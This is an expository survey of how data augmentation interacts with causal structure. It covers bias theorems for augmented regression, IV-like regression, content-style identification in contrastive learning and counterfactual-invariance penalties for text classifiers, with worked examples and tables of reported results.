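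### Why the causal error cannot rise

Theorem 3 of Akbar and colleagues proves that the causal error never rises in a linear model with normally distributed variables and unlimited data, provided that the augmentation adds independent noise only in directions that $f$ ignores. The argument is short. Such noise changes neither the outcome nor the covariance between the inputs and $\xi$, so the only change is in the covariance of the inputs:

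$$b_{\text{aug}} = (\Sigma + \Sigma_G)^{-1} v$$

where $\Sigma_G$ is the covariance of the noise. We can always choose new coordinates in which the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the noise is uncorrelated too, with variance $d_i$ in coordinate $i$. If $u_i$ is plain regression's bias in that coordinate, then

$$\text{plain error} = \sum_i u_i^2, \qquad \text{augmented error} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{(1+d_i)^2}$$

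No $d_i$ is negative, so no term can grow. On the farms, noise of variance $s$ gives an error of $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6}/(1+\frac{2s}{3})^2$. The noise affects only the coordinate that contributed $\frac{1}{6}$, so the error cannot fall below $\frac{1}{2}$.

Augmentation leaves the error unchanged only if $u_i = 0$ wherever $d_i$ is positive. In the original coordinates, this means $\Sigma_G\, b = 0$, so plain regression's bias has no component along the augmented directions.

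In the theorem as printed, the errors are instead equal exactly when $E[GX \mid G]$, the average input for a given augmentation, is orthogonal to $E[X \mid \xi]$, the average input for a given residual. In this model that condition is $\Sigma_G\, v = 0$, whereas the condition above is $\Sigma_G\, \Sigma^{-1} v = 0$. The last step of the printed proof treats the two as equivalent and loses the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$. They are equivalent when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but not in general.

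Suppose that wealth affects fertiliser but not paint, and that some farms are near a shop that sells both. With $m$ for closeness to the shop, $X_1 = c + m + n_1$ and $X_2 = m + n_2$. Paint is now uncorrelated with the residual, so according to the printed condition, adding noise to it should not help. But plain regression gives the weights (1.40, −0.20). For the same amount of fertiliser, a farm with more paint is probably closer to the shop and less wealthy, so the regression uses paint to correct the estimate of wealth. Adding unlimited noise to paint changes the weights to (1.33, 0) and reduces the causal error from 0.40 to 0.33.

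The printed condition can also fail in the other direction. If each farm's paint is its fertiliser plus a random amount, paint is correlated with the residual, but plain regression already gives it a weight of 0, so adding noise to paint changes nothing. This mistake doesn't affect the inequality, but it does change the practical advice. A useful augmentation targets inputs that plain regression weights wrongly, which need not be the inputs that the confounder affects.

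### Augmentation as an imperfect instrument

Economists often deal with hidden confounders by finding an instrumental variable, which affects the input, affects the outcome only through the input, and is unrelated to the confounder. A lottery that gives away fertiliser would be one example. If winners use 2 more units of fertiliser than losers and harvest 2 more units of crop, each unit of fertiliser adds 1 unit to the harvest. Wealth doesn't distort the comparison because the lottery picks winners at random.

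The random change $G$ also affects the input, is unrelated to the confounder and can affect the outcome only through the input. But it is like a lottery that gives away only paint. Winners and losers have the same harvests, so we learn that paint has no effect but learn nothing about fertiliser. Instrumental-variable regression then has infinitely many solutions, because any weight on fertiliser fits equally well.

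Akbar and colleagues call such a variable "IV-like" and add the plain training error to settle the choice:

$$\text{instrumental-variable error} + \alpha \times \text{plain error}$$

They prove that the weights minimising this sum have the lowest possible error under the most damaging augmentation of a limited size, and that the limit grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. With unlimited data, these weights are the same as those from ordinary augmentation with the noise variance multiplied by $1 + 1/\alpha$. On the farms, noise of variance 1 with $\alpha = 0.1$ acts like noise of variance 11. The causal error is 0.50 instead of 0.56, close to its value under unlimited noise, but the weight on fertiliser is still too high at 1.48.

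### Simulated and real data

Akbar and colleagues simulated a linear model with 32 inputs and 2,048 examples. The augmentation added noise in all 31 directions that $f$ ignores. They kept the augmented dataset the same size as the original, so that any gain would not come from extra examples. As they strengthened the confounding, plain regression got worse, but augmentation reduced the error and IV-like regression reduced it further. Using the augmentation purely as an instrument was unstable. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked best, whereas in the theory a smaller $\alpha$ is always at least as good.

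This was a favourable test because the simulation used the true $f$ to construct the augmentation. Knowing the 31 of 32 directions that $f$ ignores leaves only the size and sign of the effect to estimate. The pattern was still similar when the simulation included each direction with probability only 2/3.

The researchers ran a physical test using 12 datasets from an optical device. A laptop screen shows a 3 × 3 pixel image, a webcam records it, and a light sensor produces a voltage. A hidden setting confounds the image and the voltage because it controls two lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor. The datasets include this setting, so the researchers could estimate the true effect and compare each method's estimate with it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

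| Augmentation | Plain regression | With augmentation | IV-like regression (three ways of choosing $\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and flips | 0.827 | 0.617 | 0.619–0.623 |
| Shuffling the pixels | 0.827 | 0.513 | 0.527–0.540 |
| Random noise | 0.827 | 0.707 | 0.639–0.662 |
| All of these | 0.823 | 0.513 | 0.509–0.574 |

Every augmentation improved on plain regression by more than the standard errors, which were between about 0.08 and 0.09, so the results show that augmentation removed a lot of bias. They don't show that it recovered the effect, because even the best average in the table is no better than the score of exactly 0.5 that a model would get by ignoring the image.

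Akbar and colleagues write that IV-like regression dominates simple augmentation, but none of these differences exceeds the standard errors. For rotations and pixel shuffling, all three versions of IV-like regression scored slightly worse. The random noise also violates the theorem's assumption, since changing a pixel's brightness should change the voltage. The noise may have helped partly by shrinking the weights. They added noise with a tenth of the inputs' covariance, which in a purely linear fit divides every weight by 1.1.

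Their last test used the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues. To apply the theory, they treated the image as the cause of the label. Let $f(x)$ be 1 for a high digit and 0 for a low one. Since a quarter of the labels are wrong, setting the image to $x$ produces the label "high" with probability $0.25 + 0.5f(x)$, and rounding this probability gives the true class. They augmented the images with small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position. This improved substantially on plain training. IV-like regression with a cross-validated $\alpha$ did best overall, although several methods for comparing training sets came close.

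### Why augmentation can still do harm

Since the theorem rules out any loss, Akbar and colleagues advise using augmentations generously, and even suggest trying every one that doesn't change the output of $f$, in the hope that some will reduce the bias. In several experiments, however, augmentation has done worse than no augmentation.

The usual reason is that $f$ does not ignore the augmentation. Adding unlimited noise to the fertiliser records instead of the paint records changes the weights to (0, 1), so the regression attributes the whole harvest to paint. The causal error rises from 0.67 to 2.00. Gao and colleagues observed similar damage in practice. CutMix lowered the tumour detector's accuracy on new hospitals from 65.2% to 60.9%, which they suggest happened because it mixed the shapes of cells from different slides. SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of a recording, lowered the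 score for recognising birds from 27.8 to 22.8, probably because it can blank out the call. The losses Ilse and colleagues found when they applied all ten transformations fit the same explanation, at least where posture helped to identify the object.

Some methods called augmentation learn the patterns in a dataset and generate entirely new rows, including the outcome, rather than altering an input and keeping its measured outcome. Gajewski and colleagues tested three general-purpose generators of this kind, CTGAN, TVAE and ARF, on data from the Causal Chamber, a physical apparatus whose true causal graph is known from its construction. All three led to worse predictions than no augmentation. The theorem does not apply to them, because nothing guarantees that the generated outcomes are correct.

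When data are scarce, even correctly labelled augmented copies can increase a model's error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives cases of this for models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. For instance, suppose the truth is $Y = X_1 + X_2$, a third input is irrelevant, and the only training example is (1, 0, 0) with outcome 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (1, 0, 0). Adding the altered copy (2, −1, 1), whose outcome is still 1, changes the smallest fitting weights to (1, 0.5, −0.5). This improves the weight on $X_2$ but makes the previously correct weight on $X_3$ wrong. If the inputs are independent and $X_3$ has more than three times the variance of $X_2$, the total error rises. Enough varied examples would determine all three weights and prevent this.

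The guarantee also depends on how we measure the error. The theorem assumes that someone assigns inputs in the same combinations as in the training data. But in the simulation and the optical test, Akbar and colleagues weight the errors in all coefficients equally, which corresponds to setting each input independently. On the farms this error is $b_1^2 + b_2^2$. It starts at 0.22, falls to 0.20 when the noise on paint has variance 1, and then rises towards 0.25. Once the variance exceeds 6, augmentation gives a larger error than plain regression, even though $f$ does not depend on paint and the data are unlimited.

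### Features that vary by domain but remain predictive

A grain merchant who wants to predict the harvests of new farms, without changing anything about them, cares about ordinary squared prediction error rather than causal error. Knowing how much paint the farms use helps the merchant, because paint use indicates wealth. As the noise added to paint grows without limit, the squared prediction error rises from 1.33 to 1.50.

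Habitat in camera-trap photographs is useful for prediction in the same way. Gao and colleagues analyse this with a linear model in which each camera has $p$ background attributes. Of these, $p_r$ describe the habitat and help to predict the label, and the rest are spurious. The photographs show every attribute with some noise. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of an attribute between cameras, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ their ratio, and $\beta$ the effects of the habitat attributes on the label. The habitat visible in a photograph then accounts for

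$$L = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\tau^2 \lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

of the variance in the label. When $\gamma^2 = 10$, for example, the photographs reveal 10/11, or 91%, of the variance that habitat contributes.

Randomising the whole background makes all of this information useless, so the error on new cameras is exactly $L$ higher than the best linear model's, for any number of training cameras $D$.

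Plain training has a different problem. With fewer cameras than background attributes, some combination of irrelevant details will match the habitat by chance at the training cameras. More photographs from the same cameras would only repeat the coincidence. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected extra error is at least

$$L\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right) \quad \text{when } D < p$$

Flipping the pictures gives the same result, because it doesn't alter the background attributes that coincide.

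Randomising only the spurious attributes solves both problems. The model has to learn about just $p_r$ attributes instead of $p$, and once there are enough cameras the extra error shrinks roughly as $\log D / D$. In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 5 habitat attributes, 500 spurious ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$. With 200 cameras, the formulas give these values:

| Background attributes randomised | Extra error on new cameras, as a share of $L$ |
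|---|---|
| None | at least 60% |
| All | exactly 100% |
| Only the spurious ones | at most 6% |

These results assume unlimited photographs from each camera. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, randomising everything beat plain training when there were few cameras, but fell behind as the number of cameras grew. That may explain why pasting animals onto arbitrary backgrounds still worked better than no augmentation in the real photographs.

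The real photographs can also be used to check whether habitat was the useful part of the background. Gao and colleagues got almost the same score on new cameras when they chose backgrounds from the same country (36.7) as when they chose them from cameras that had recorded the same species (36.5).

The gains are smaller with a stronger starting model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, randomising only the spurious features raised the camera-trap score from 43.5 to 45.5 and the tumour detector's accuracy from 96.0% to 97.1%.

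## Augmentation without labels: separating content from style

The methods described so far train on labelled examples, but augmentation can also teach a network what to ignore when there are no labels. In contrastive self-supervised learning, a program makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, called views. An encoder network turns each view into a list of numbers called its representation. Training makes the representations of two views of the same photograph more similar and those of different photographs less similar. Someone can later train a simple classifier on the representations, using far fewer labels.

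If two views show the same cow with differently shifted colours, the encoder can match them more easily by ignoring colour. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, this kind of training recovers exactly what the two views share.

### The second view as a counterfactual

Their model divides the hidden factors behind an image into content $c$, which the augmentation never changes, and style $s$, which it may change:

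$$\begin{aligned} c &:= f_c(u_c) && \text{(content)}\\ s &:= f_s(c, u_s) && \text{(style)}\\ x &:= f(c, s) && \text{(first view)}\\ \tilde{x} &:= f(c, \tilde{s}) && \text{(second view)} \end{aligned}$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the altered style, and the $u$ terms are noise as before. Content can affect style, as when a flower's species influences its colour.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret the second view as a counterfactual version of the first, with the same content but a different style. The intervention on style is soft because the new style can depend on the old one, as when the hue shifts by at most 30°. In practice, a program edits the finished image, so, as in the supervised case, we have to ask whether the edit is equivalent to an intervention on style.

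This model includes no labels. If the augmentation changes colour, colour counts as style, even when a botanist later wants to sort flowers by colour.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem concerns an encoder $g$ that gives $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$E\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the representations of two views. An encoder that gave every picture the same representation would make this term zero, so the second term rewards entropy, $H$, which is highest when the representations are spread evenly over the available range. A common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, approaches this objective as the number of pictures in each comparison grows.

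The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The function $f$ is smooth and invertible, so each picture determines its content and style exactly.
- The probability density of content and style is smooth and positive almost everywhere, so any combination can occur, however rarely.
- The augmentation leaves content exactly the same. Each style factor has some chance of changing, and the possible new values include all those close to the old one.
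- The number of outputs, $n_c$, equals the number of content dimensions, and training finds the best possible encoder with unlimited data.

Under these assumptions, $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The proof first shows that some encoder matches every pair of views exactly and spreads its representations evenly, so the best encoder must do both. If its output depended on a style factor, some pairs of views would differ in that factor and get different representations. This would contradict the exact match, so the output depends only on content. The even spread prevents the encoder from merging different contents.

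This argument works even if each augmentation changes style only slightly. In the supervised case, hue rotations of at most 30° were too weak to hide colour. Here, exact agreement between views makes the representation the same at 0° and 20°, at 20° and 40°, and so on around the colour wheel, provided the data include images at the intermediate hues. If every digit starts out exactly red or exactly green, no pair of views connects the two groups, and the second assumption fails.

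"Identified up to an invertible map" means that the representation contains all the information about content and nothing else, but possibly in another form. Suppose the content is an object's horizontal position $a$ and vertical position $b$. The encoder might output $a + b$ and $a - b$. Each output mixes the two positions, but half their sum gives $a$ and half their difference gives $b$. The map can also be much more complicated, so a simple classifier may be unable to use information that the theorem guarantees is present.

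Style can also remain predictable from a representation that contains only content. If $s = c + u_s$, where $c$ and $u_s$ are independent and have equal variances, then content accounts for half the variance in style. A representation that contains only the animal still lets us guess that a cow is standing on grass. Covering the grass with sand would not change that representation, so the guess is based on the animal rather than the landscape.

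### Invariance as an explicit penalty

A slightly earlier method, Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms (ReLIC), adds the causal requirement directly to the loss. In its causal graph, content and style are independent causes of the image, and only content affects the labels of later tasks. Intervening on style therefore cannot change the probability of a label given the content, and it should not change predictions from a good representation either.

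ReLIC has no labels to train on, so it uses a substitute task in which the network identifies which photograph a view came from. Each photograph is its own class, and a later task such as telling cows from camels merges these classes into larger ones. If the probabilities of individual photographs don't depend on style, their totals for "cow" and "camel" don't either. This argument fails if the later task's labels depend on style.

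The follow-up *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022) describes the two parts of the loss:

$$\text{contrastive loss} + \beta \times \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the network's probability distribution over the candidate photographs, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero only if both views give the same distribution. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

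Suppose the network must match a view of a red car to one of three candidates: the original photograph, a red lorry and a blue bus. It gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. After the augmentation turns the car blue, the probabilities become 0.80, 0.01 and 0.19. The contrastive loss is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.22$ in both cases, because it depends only on the probability of the correct photograph. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.53, so the penalty detects that the network is still using colour to compare the car with other vehicles.

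### A test on rendered images

To see what real augmentations preserve, von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a collection of computer-rendered scenes. Each scene contains an object from one of seven classes, and ten other factors control the object's position and rotation, the spotlight and the colours. Some factors affect others. For example, an object's hue depends partly on its class.

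The researchers trained encoders with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, and then tried to predict each factor from the representation. They compared views made by ordinary edits to the finished image with views made by changing the factors themselves and rendering the scene again. In this selection of the results, the class score is the proportion of correct predictions, and guessing would score 0.14. The other scores are the share of variation explained, from 0 to 1.

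| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Rendered with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Rendered with new positions and hues | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

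With small crops alone, the encoder kept the background's hue and lost everything else. A small crop may miss the object, and two crops of one scene usually share a background colour, so colour is enough to match them. Adding colour distortion prevented this, and the encoder learned the class perfectly. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites a similar pattern in the original SimCLR experiments, where a simple classifier reached 56.3% accuracy after training with crops and colour distortion, but 18.8% with colour distortion alone.

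The rendered views fit the theory better than the edited pictures. Rendering scenes with new hues left the class fully recoverable, whereas colour distortion, which is supposed to change much the same factors, reduced the class score to 0.42. Cropping was also a poor substitute for moving the object, since the object's position remained fairly predictable. Object hue still scored about 0.30 after rendering with new hues, which is consistent with the theorem because the class gives some information about the hue.

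### When a task needs the discarded factor

The choice of augmentation therefore determines what counts as style before anyone has chosen a task. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that red cars are harder to distinguish from yellow ones if the encoder has learned to ignore colour.

One experiment measured the effect using rotation. A classifier using representations from MoCo, a standard contrastive method, identified which of four orientations a picture had with 61.1% accuracy. Adding random rotation to the augmentations reduced this to 43.3%, while object recognition accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 79.4%. Giving both views the same random rotation raised orientation accuracy only to 45.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which treats a rotation shared by both views as content that the encoder should keep.

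Standard colour jitter randomly changes a picture's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, and turns some pictures grey. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) trained encoders on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures of 100 kinds of object. They then trained simple classifiers on the encoders' representations to recognise either those objects or 102 kinds of flower.

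| Colour changes during training | Objects (%) | Flowers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93 | 36.47 |
| Standard jitter | 59.93 | 30.00 |
| Standard jitter without grey pictures | 41.96 | 36.96 |
| Planckian jitter | 47.31 | 42.75 |
| Standard and Planckian representations together | 63.54 | 51.66 |

The standard jitter raised accuracy on objects by 18 percentage points and lowered it on flowers by more than 6. Shape is usually enough to recognise a chair, but colour helps to distinguish one flower from another. Without the grey pictures, the results were nearly the same as with no colour changes, so almost all of the effect came from those pictures.

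Planckian jitter imitates a change in lighting, from warm lamplight to bluish daylight. In causal terms, it intervenes on the light but not the petals, so the encoder can learn to ignore the lighting without ignoring the flower's colour. It did better on both tasks than training without colour changes, but worse than standard jitter on objects. Zini and colleagues explain that strong colour changes force the encoder to learn more about shape and texture.

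The harm to flower classification did not persist with larger pictures. With encoders trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection, the standard jitter gave 93.16% on flowers and Planckian jitter 90.29%. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are already distinctive enough at that resolution. Planckian jitter still did better on textures, at 77.42% against 71.44%. Whether a discarded factor matters therefore depends on the task and on what other information the picture contains.

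Supervised training can cause a similar loss. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, trained a robot arm to pick up a red or blue ball of the same shape on command. The arm succeeded in 78.8% of trials when trained without augmentation, but in at most 48.8% when trained with random changes that included any shift of hue. Keeping the hue fixed and varying the other properties raised success to 95.0%.

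One could stop changing colour when a task needs it, but an encoder usually has to serve many tasks. Xiao and colleagues instead trained several representations from one shared network, each invariant to all but one of the augmentations. With rotation among the augmentations, the shared network reached 65.2% accuracy at identifying a picture's orientation and 80.2% at identifying objects. Zini and colleagues joined the representations from two separately trained encoders, as in the last row of the table.

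*Feature Dropout* (2022) takes a more sceptical view of cases like these, concluding that invariance cannot be the whole explanation of why contrastive learning works. If colour jitter were meant to make encoders ignore colour, converting every picture to grey would be simpler, but practitioners don't usually do this because many tasks need colour. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reaches a compatible result mathematically. If an altered view doesn't fully determine what a task needs, there is a limit to how well a representation that hardly varies between views can arrange the pictures for that task. However, too much variation between views makes different pictures hard to tell apart.

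### Partly shared factors and individual factors

With more than two views, the content common to all of them can leave out useful information. *DISCERN* (2026) gives an example with three views: the first two contain $Z_{\text{sh}}$ and $Z_{12}$, but the third contains only $Z_{\text{sh}}$. The content common to all three cannot reveal $Z_{12}$, even though the first two show it perfectly. For instance, two scans might show a tumour that a third kind of scan misses.

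The theorem also assumes a known number of content dimensions. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) removes this requirement in a related setting by penalising the encoder for using more style dimensions than necessary, which keeps content out of the style part.

*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) addresses the tangling of content factors, such as the encoder that outputs $a + b$ and $a - b$ instead of the two positions. Smith's augmentations move the factors randomly around a stable average, and each picture has its own recorded strength $s$ that controls how far they move. For example, the horizontal shift could have variance $e^{s}$ and the vertical shift $e^{2s}$. If the two variances were always equal, the sum and difference of the positions would be uncorrelated, just like the positions themselves, and a learner would have no reason to prefer either description.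 Unequal variances make the sum and difference correlated, so a learner that looks for independent factors can rule them out. Smith proves that if the random movements are normally distributed and some further conditions hold, factors whose variances respond differently to the strengths can be identified individually, up to order, scale and a constant shift.

Smith tested this on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, using horizontal position, vertical position and size as the factors. The average correlation between each factor and its matching output rose from 0.837 to 0.932 when the augmentation strengths varied moderately between pictures. The representation as a whole predicted the factors about as well as before (0.85 against 0.88). With the largest variation in strength, the correlation fell to 0.579, possibly because the shifts had become too large. The method separates factors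 that are already known, because Smith had to design each augmentation to move one of them.

It is less clear how much of this theory applies to encoders in ordinary use. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such proofs usually assume unlimited data and describe augmentations as changes to hidden factors, whereas practitioners edit pixels. They also cite a 2024 study by Moutakanni and colleagues suggesting that people may not need prior knowledge to design augmentations, and list how far this is true as an open question.

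## How the direction of causation changes what an edit must achieve

Contrastive training rewards an encoder for giving two views of a picture the same representation. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define a similar property for classifiers. Let $Z$ be a nuisance variable, such as the genre of a film, and let $X(z)$ be the review that would have existed had the genre been $z$ and everything else the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

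$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

For example, changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a review should not change the predicted star rating.

Since nobody can observe the counterfactual reviews, Veitch and colleagues derive statistical signatures that every invariant classifier must show in ordinary data. Which signature applies depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

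### Three parts of the input

Suppose the task is to predict whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, and the nuisance is the reviewer's sentiment. Shoppers vote after reading, so the task is causal. Veitch and colleagues divide the text into three parts:

- $X_Z^\perp$ is the part that the nuisance doesn't affect, such as the measurements the reviewer gives.
- $X_Y^\perp$ is the part that has no effect on the label, such as the choice between "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!".
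- $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is affected by the nuisance and also affects the label. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, for instance, and readers may find it more helpful.

Predicting a star rating from a film review is anticausal if the reviewer wrote the text to explain the rating, because the causal arrows then run from label to text. $X_Z^\perp$ is the part of the text affected by the rating but not the genre, $X_Y^\perp$ is the part affected by the genre but not the rating, and $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ is the part affected by both. In either causal direction, a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when it uses only $X_Z^\perp$.

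Veitch and colleagues call the association between label and nuisance purely spurious if $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ together contain all the information the text has about the label, so that $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ adds nothing useful.

### Which independence to expect

An invariant classifier depends only on $X_Z^\perp$, so if $X_Z^\perp$ is independent of the nuisance, the classifier's predictions are too. The d-separation rules show when this independence holds.

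In the anticausal case with a confounder $U$, the path is $X_Z^\perp \leftarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$. For example, fans of romantic comedies may give all films higher ratings than horror fans do. This path is open, but holding the rating $Y$ fixed closes it, so predictions should be independent of the genre $Z$ among reviews with the same rating.

In the causal case with a confounder, the path is $X_Z^\perp \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$. Both arrows at the label $Y$ point into it, so the path is closed and predictions should be independent of sentiment $Z$ overall. Conditioning on the label would open the path. Suppose book reviews are more cheerful than others and book buyers vote more often. Among reviews voted helpful, a gloomy one is less likely to be about a book, so its votes are more likely to be due to its content. Even an invariant classifier would then tend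 to score the gloomy reviews in this group higher.

Selection is another source of correlation. It occurs when a dataset includes only examples that meet a condition related to both the label and the nuisance. For instance, it might include only films with at least 100 reviews, which horror films reach only if they are excellent. In the causal case, holding the label fixed closes the path that selection opens, but it can open another through $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. The result therefore requires a purely spurious association.

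| Structure | Signature of an invariant classifier |
|---|---|
| Anticausal, with confounding or selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Causal, with confounding but no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Causal, with selection but no confounding, purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $\mid Y$ means "among examples with the same label".

### The cost of the wrong signature

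In this example, 80 of 100 reviews of romances are positive, as are 20 of 100 reviews of horror films. The task is anticausal, and the wording always reveals the verdict. The table shows how many reviews of each kind three classifiers label as positive.

| Classifier | Positive romance (80) | Negative romance (20) | Positive horror (20) | Negative horror (80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
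| Uses only the verdict | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Equal shares, using genre | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 70% |
| Equal shares, ignoring genre | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% |

The classifier that uses only the verdict is invariant and has the correct signature, because it treats positive reviews alike in both genres. But it labels 80% of romances and 20% of horror films positive, so it violates $f(X) \perp Z$.

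Forcing the two shares to be equal, a condition called demographic parity in fairness research, lowers accuracy by at least 30 percentage points. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that under this condition the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their true rates of positive labels, which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The second classifier reaches this limit, but it rejects 30 positive romance reviews and no positive horror reviews, so the wrong condition has made its predictions depend on genre. A classifier that doesn't use genre can equalise the shares only by ignoring the verdict as well.

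### Does labelling by people make a task causal?

The disagreement over the direction of causation in animal photographs extends to text. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, determine the direction by the order in which people produced the data. They class review sentiment as anticausal because the writer's opinion came before the text, and summarisation as causal because the article came before the summary. Classifying the intent behind a message is anticausal if the author states the intent before writing, and causal if someone else infers it from the message.

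In the dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, one speaker holds that pictures cause their labels and that inputs cause labels in most supervised learning. The other points out exceptions, such as an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the distinction "somewhat vexed" and treats text as the cause of sentiment labels in a toy model. But Eisenstein also co-wrote the paper by Veitch and colleagues, which treats review scores as the cause of the text.

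One dataset may contain both directions of causation. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a review can get its rating. The reviewer may choose a rating and then write a review to justify it, the reviewer may write the review first and then choose a rating based on it, or someone else may infer the rating from the text. Predicting the rating from the text is anticausal only in the first case.

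Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer from the reviews themselves whether the text or the rating came first. They used the peak-end rule from psychology, which says that quick judgements of an experience mostly reflect its most intense moment and its end. They classed the text as coming first if the rating was closer to the average sentiment of all the sentences, and the rating as coming first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. They classed the text as coming first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. They had no record of how the reviewers decided, so the accuracy of these figures depends on how well the rule identifies the order.

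Knowing that people labelled the data is not enough to determine which signature applies. If outsiders had labelled the 200 film reviews and recovered every verdict, the numbers in the table would be the same, and equalising the shares would still lose 30 points. The signature for causal tasks fails here because it requires $X_Z^\perp$ to be independent of the nuisance. The writer's verdict affects the wording and is correlated with genre, so the wording is correlated with genre before any annotator reads it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when a common cause links $X_Z^\perp$ and the nuisance.

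### Experiments with reviews

Veitch and colleagues tested the signatures by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with an added penalty. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of the nuisance, and so enforces $f(X) \perp Z$. The conditional penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label, and so enforces $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

One test used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with an artificial nuisance added. One of two meaningless suffixes was attached to common words such as "the", and reviews were selected so that the suffix agreed with the rating only 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes then gave an exact counterfactual. The task was treated as anticausal. With the conditional penalty, as few as 1.4% of predicted ratings changed after the swap, with little effect on accuracy. The lowest figure for the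 marginal penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of it reduced accuracy.

The researchers then used the reviewer's sentiment as the nuisance in two more natural tasks. The causal task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and it had 58,393 training examples. The anticausal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and it had 157,616 examples. Label and sentiment agreed in 30% of training examples in both tasks. As a test, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive, much as in the table of film reviews.

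The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the correlation changed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as label and sentiment agreed more often in the test data, and for helpfulness it was below chance at 80% agreement. The penalised models were somewhat less accurate on data that resembled the training set, because they no longer used the correlation.

To create the correlation in the helpfulness task, the researchers required different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews. This makes sentiment a direct cause of the label, so the task doesn't quite match the confounded case in the theory. The signature is still $f(X) \perp Z$, because the arrows from $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ both point into the label.

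In a more recent comparison, *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found much smaller benefits from such penalties. They used two collections of clinical notes and one of hate speech, each drawn from two sources. In training, positive labels were about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the test data reversed this ratio. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of source and label where it did worst.

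| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.57 |
| Penalty on differences between distributions (MMD) | 0.58 |
| Conditional adversarial training (CDANN) | 0.56 |
| Repeating examples from rare combinations | 0.64 |
| Discarding examples from common combinations | 0.65 |

The two resampling methods removed the correlation from the training data, which is also the purpose of augmentation. They did this without editing any texts, but they needed a record of each text's source.

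### When the invariant classifier is also the best one

Veitch and colleagues prove conditions under which the most accurate invariant classifier in the training data remains the most accurate invariant classifier in a new setting. The causal graph and label frequencies must stay the same, and only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule may change. These conditions are enough in an anticausal task. In a causal task, the association must also be purely spurious, and there must be only selection or only confounding. If there is confounding, the confounder's effect on the label must add to the effect of $X_Z^\perp$, without interaction between them.

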